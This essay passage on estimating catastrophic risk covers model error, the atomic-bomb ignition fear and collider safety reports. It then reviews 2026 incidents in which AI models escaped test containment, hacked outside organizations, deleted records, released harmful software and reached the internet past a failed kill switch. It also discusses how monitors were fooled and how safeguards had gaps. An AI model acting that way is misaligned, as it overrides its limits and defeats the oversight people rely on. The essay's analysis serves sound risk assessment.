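The second term of the formula is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 1 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The second term is then 1 in 10 million, so the total risk is about a hundred times the stated figure. The second term remains even if a report calls a catastrophe impossible, which makes the first term zero.

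### Where the two extra numbers come from

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and his co-authors start with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. That rate may be lower in physics than in medicine.

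An estimate can go wrong at three levels. The underlying theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heat. The model can leave something out even if the theory is right. Or someone can miscalculate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Small slips are common. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though most errors of this kind would not overturn a paper's conclusion.

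There is hardly any evidence about the risk if the argument is flawed. A reasonable starting point is the risk that a well-informed person would have estimated without the argument. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe does not mean that the bridge will fall. In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is, which raises the total risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Other guesses give very different totals.

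| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk given a flaw is 1 in 100 | Total if it is 1 in 10,000 | Total if it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 900 million |

The formula therefore cannot make a doubtful number accurate, but it does show that nobody should accept an estimate of one in a billion without good reason to think both extra numbers are very small.

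Allowing for model error raises tiny estimates because almost every other possible value is higher, and likewise lowers estimates close to 100%. If an argument puts the risk of extinction at 99%, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 20%, the total is about 91%. The correction can raise or lower estimates in between. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If an argument gives 5% and has a 30% chance of being flawed, the total is 3.8% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and 9.5% if it is 20%.

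Someone might object that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. People can also justify some very small probabilities. The chance of winning a lottery is often far below one in a million, but the rules are simple and people can check the calculation against many past draws.

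### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to work on nuclear weapon design. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, as he recalled in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

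Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, Trinity. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react almost every time they collided hard enough. The losses still always exceeded the gains. At the narrowest margin, they were about 1.6 times as large, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could have produced in enough air.

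The three physicists could not rule out a more complicated way for the air to burn, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They gave no probability of catastrophe, which the physicist Adrian Kent emphasizes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) because a famous probability appeared later. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been prepared to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

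Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure, but he infers that Compton probably did state it, because Compton apparently never corrected the article. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

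Even if Compton did set this limit, a calculated risk just below it would not have been enough. If the calculation had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk given such a flaw was 1 in 1,000, model error alone would have added a risk of 1 in 100,000, more than three times the limit. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises the scientists for taking the danger seriously but is not sure they managed it successfully. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and they had a strong motive to conclude that the bomb was safe to test. He suggests that a second team should have analyzed the problem independently and a "red team" should have made the best possible case against going ahead.

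### Castle Bravo

Ord's main evidence that such calculations can fail is Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that yielded about two and a half times the predicted energy. The designers had expected one form of lithium in the bomb to be inert, but it contributed more than the form they were counting on. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers had more time and knew more about fusion than the physicists who had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

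Both calculations could go wrong by omitting an important reaction. An error by a factor of two and a half in the wrong direction would have eliminated the narrowest safety margin in the 1946 report, but the atmosphere would still have been safe because the bombs could not have heated enough air to the temperature where that margin applied. The atmosphere argument also needed less precision than a yield prediction, since it only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains. Castle Bravo shows that expert calculations can contain large errors, but it is a single case, remembered because it went wrong, so it does not show how often they do.

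### Safety reports for particle colliders

In 1999, some people worried that a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. Apart from vacuum decay, the main fear was that it would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain a type of quark not found in ordinary atoms. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes two physicists who said that for this to happen, strangelets would have to exist, be reasonably stable, have a negative charge, and be something RHIC could produce. The physicists considered most of these conditions unlikely.

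Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions created dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest. One group, led by Arnon Dar, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets they produced would slow down, end up in stars and make them explode, so astronomers would see more of these explosions than they do.

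Dar's group concluded that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million. The other group, led by Wit Busza, calculated limits from the survival of the Moon. In their revised paper, the limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

Kent argued that most of these limits were too high to be reassuring by themselves. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to an average of 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. This multiplication is a standard way to compare small risks of large disasters, though the leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd". Kent also noted that British rules for nuclear waste set a target risk below one in a million a year for a small group of people. Applying the same standard to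 everyone on Earth would require a risk below about 1 in 10^15 a year.

The figure of 120 deaths is based on the physicists' upper limits for the risk and is not a forecast. The true risk could have been zero, as current theory implies. Kent argued that anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. He did not examine whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient without a limit.

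Some of the physicists had misread their own results. Busza's group first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the phrase after Kent objected. Dar's group wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but at their limit of 2 in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%. The limits from the Moon were also less strict than they looked, because the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the risk had been exactly at the limit. Requiring 95% confidence would make each limit about three times as high. Kent's own article gave one of the limits as twice its correct value, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader asked about it.

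Ord and his co-authors counted about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Model error would then at least double the calculated limit unless the risk given a flaw were less than one in a million. They also say that Tegmark and Bostrom's objection about observers and survival demonstrated a flaw, which nobody noticed until RHIC had been running for five years. This example is less secure than it seemed in 2008, because the objection fails if Thomas is right that people can treat their own survival as evidence.

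The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, raised the fear that a collision would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail:

1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
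2. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless.
3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

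Using three arguments is a better response to model error than giving a lower estimate based on one. But the three arguments, like layered checks on nuclear warnings, protect much less if a single mistake could undermine them all.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability of less than 1 in 10^40. No one could justify such a figure as an overall risk, because doing so would require near-certainty that physicists had not misunderstood something important.

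Ord and his co-authors thought that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report's argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. There was some reason to assume it, though, because the LHC could make black holes only if gravity behaved very differently at tiny distances from what standard theory predicts, and nobody had evidence that it did. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that would be almost as likely with a risk of one in a million as with no risk.

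### How rigorous the methods are

Few existential risks can be calculated in as much detail as those from colliders. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They used their own informal judgment to rate each method on criteria including rigor, how well it handles uncertainty, and how easily a small research group could use it.

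| Method | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models and past frequencies | Low | Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured expert panels | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
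| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low |

The easiest methods are generally the least rigorous, which helps explain why weak estimates are so common. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without directly referring to a model, data or an analytical argument. The review recommended more use of structured panels, and the 2022 forecasting tournament has since partly met this recommendation.

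Two groups of researchers estimated the risk that a laboratory studying modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they disagreed about the two probabilities.

Beard and colleagues also found that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. One often-cited estimate for supervolcanoes is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it too pessimistic. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper as having used the apparent absence of alien civilizations to calculate the risk of extinction, but its author never published it, and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online. A figure that appears in several places may therefore come from a single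 estimate that is weak or impossible to check.

### Checking a published estimate

Finding the original source is the most useful first step. Its figure often refers to a different event or period from the one in the headline, or is an upper limit that later writers reported as an estimate. The source may also include a range or a warning that they left out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) sets a good example by stating separately how likely an outcome is and how confident its scientists are in that judgment.

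A reader can test an estimate by changing its least certain input by a factor of ten. If the estimate also changes by a factor of ten, it is only as reliable as that input. Some methods also predict smaller and more frequent disasters, which makes them easier to test. For example, a model of asteroid impacts should correctly predict how often small impacts occur. If it doesn't, its estimate for large impacts deserves little trust.

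When an estimate of a risk well below 1 in 1,000 rests on a single argument, the reader should ask who has tried to find a mistake in it. Independent recalculation is more useful than praise from colleagues who share the same assumptions, and critics with no stake in the project are especially helpful. A second argument helps most if it uses different evidence and theory.

The reader should also check whether the estimate already allows for model error, which the collider limits did not. A forecaster who gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen may already have raised the figure to allow for mistakes in their reasoning, and applying the formula would then count the same doubt twice. If they have not, a 1% chance that their reasoning is seriously wrong, with a 5% risk of extinction if it is, would make the total risk about six times as high.

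## Judging what has kept AI systems from causing a catastrophe so far

AI systems have not caused a global catastrophe, but their record is too short to be reassuring. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above about 63%, by the same test that rules out annual risks of nuclear war above 4%. The reason for the record therefore matters more than its length. AI systems may lack the ability to do great harm, safeguards may have stopped them, training may have given them acceptable aims, or people may have been lucky.

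| What has prevented a catastrophe | What to expect as AI systems improve |
|---|---|
| They lack the ability | The risk rises, perhaps suddenly, once they gain it |
| Safeguards stop them | The risk stays low only if safeguards improve as fast as the systems' ability to get around them |
| They have acceptable aims | The risk stays low for as long as training keeps producing such aims |
| Luck | A catastrophe comes sooner or later, even if the systems do not improve |

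Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an AI attempts something catastrophic this year, a 1 in 10 chance that safeguards miss the attempt, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it then succeeds. The risk is 1 in 100,000. It would also be 1 in 100,000 if those chances were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 50 and 1 in 2. But if AI became so capable that every attempt that safeguards missed succeeded, the risk would rise to 1 in 100 in the first case and only 1 in 50,000 in the second. Nobody could tell which case they were in just from the absence of a catastrophe.

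### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models entered the systems of three outside organizations. A later search turned up a fourth incident. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

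All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of hacking skill. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company also sent Congress a letter saying the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, which it later walked back. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that found two kinds of misalignment. The models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they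 had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first relied too much on the models' own accounts, and relying too much on participants' accounts is also a common problem in judging the nuclear close calls.

Researchers can test for luck much more directly with AI systems than in nuclear history. Nobody can rerun October 1962 to see what would have happened if the stairway on the submarine B-59 had been clear. Anthropic can restart a model from the middle of an incident as often as it likes, and it did so with a research model that had ended its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. In most of the reruns, the model kept attacking, so the good ending was partly luck.

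Serious incidents like these seem to have been rare largely because models seldom found themselves in situations that led to them, so their rarity would be weak evidence of good aims. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. But when it recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 80% and 30% figures may overstate the danger, though, since the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly,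 that the recreated setting was a simulation.

Safeguards had little chance to prevent the four incidents, because companies normally switch off some protections when they test models' hacking skills. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. However, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning adds little protection if it accepts that reasoning as true. Such a monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated.

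The models did not hide what they had done, work with other AI systems or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. This is some evidence that they lacked the hidden, power-seeking aims that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. It is much weaker evidence that a model would behave safely if its task gave it a reason to do something worse.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers most of the possible explanations for AI's safety so far. It argues that the company's models probably do not have strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that is present in all settings. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low"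 to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behavior. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

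An earlier METR exercise helps explain why limited ability mattered so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. David Rein, who looked for weaknesses at Anthropic, found monitors that were easy to fool and some work that nobody monitored. But he found that the models were "comically bad" at important parts of the process and could not yet do meaningful damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

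The safeguards at other companies had gaps too. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often deployed no safeguards on internal models.

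The October review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. By then the company had announced that outside evaluators would get much more access in future. More access would help with the complaint about thin evidence, but it cannot change the finding that safety depended on limited ability.

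METR's verdict means that good aims in Anthropic's models are not yet well enough established to be the reason for confidence, not that the models have bad aims. METR's view is closer to the first case in the worked example, where the low risk depends mostly on attempts failing.

### How quickly limited ability could stop protecting people

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

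Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete to cause a catastrophe, but the time until an AI could complete such a task depends surprisingly little on the task's length.

| Skilled human time the task would take | Time until AI gets there, doubling every 3.6 months | Time if doubling takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 10 months | 21 months |
| 2,000 hours (about one working year) | 22 months | 45 months |
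| 20,000 hours | 34 months | 69 months |

Someone who underestimates the difficulty of a catastrophic task by a factor of ten would be wrong by only a year about when AI systems could do it. A safety argument that depends on their limited ability can therefore soon stop holding, even if it is correct today.

These dates are not forecasts of a catastrophe. METR's tasks are mostly software problems, many with answers that are easy to check. A model that succeeds at each step half the time would complete a ten-step plan about once in 1,000 attempts. A real attempt to seize power would also have to overcome opposition, and a single visible failure might alert everyone. But a model might become reliable at the individual steps long before it could carry out the whole plan alone.

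AI systems' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and Anthropic's best tests of AI research skill have also reached their ceiling. When a model passes every available test, the results cannot show that it lacks a dangerous ability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic is developing AI twice as quickly as it did last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

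### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI interrupted its work three times in 2026 after its models misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case, in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended staff access to the model and used the failures to design new tests and safeguards. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

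In August, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also introduced monitors that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. Staff would then have to stop the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false (Fortune, 2026).

On September 20, a research model got out of a training environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it reached a public chatbot and sent it 18 questions. Most gave clues about the author, and the others asked how to search the web or find another way out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating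 its most capable models until October 1.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are structured arguments based on evidence, but admits that safety cases are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the most advanced training now takes place without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. The company reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

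The September incident is better evidence of learning than of working safeguards. People stopped the training, an expensive decision that counts in OpenAI's favor. But the containment had failed, and the harm was small because the model was trying to get help with a puzzle. The incident was also far from a catastrophe, and was a close call only in that OpenAI lost control of where its model could go.

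OpenAI's new measures address what went wrong. The continual search for weaknesses is the most promising because it may find an escape route before a model uses it, whereas the earlier changes did not prevent the next incident. Offline training offers no protection after release, when many customers want agents that can use the internet. Zinner asks whether the company that lost control should alone decide when it is safe to restart.

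### Warnings or luck with small harms

On a hopeful reading of this record, frequent small failures let developers correct problems before they become serious. AI companies have an advantage over nuclear planners because they can replay an incident thousands of times, retrain the model and check whether its behavior has changed. The fall from about 80% to 30% between Mythos 5 and the newer models is the sort of improvement we would expect if this reading is right.

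The pessimistic interpretation is that companies have repeatedly lost control and escaped serious consequences only because the models lacked the ability or a reason to do much harm. Anthropic's audits before release did not warn it about misalignment this severe. Its fourth incident happened in January, but an earlier search missed it and the company did not find it until August. If a more capable model caused irreversible harm, finding out seven months later would be too late. Use is also growing. If models faced such risky situations ten times as often, cutting the rate of harmful actions from 80% to 30% would still leave almost four times as many harmful actions.

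Both interpretations fit what has happened so far, but they lead to different predictions. If companies are learning, their fixes should prevent kinds of failure that nobody had seen when the fixes were designed, and their own monitors should catch most remaining problems within minutes. If control depends on harm staying small, new kinds of failure will keep appearing, and the damage will grow as models become more capable.

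Companies can also test the explanations separately. They can instruct a model to defeat the safeguards in a sealed environment, which shows whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts. They can test a capable model's aims by giving it realistic opportunities to misbehave without telling it to. To show with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 10,000 opportunities, they would need about 30,000 runs without misbehavior. Companies can afford that many runs, but the result would mean little if the model could tell that the opportunities were fake.

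The trials would also have to persuade people outside the company. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wants investigators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions. Commercial secrecy makes this difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.
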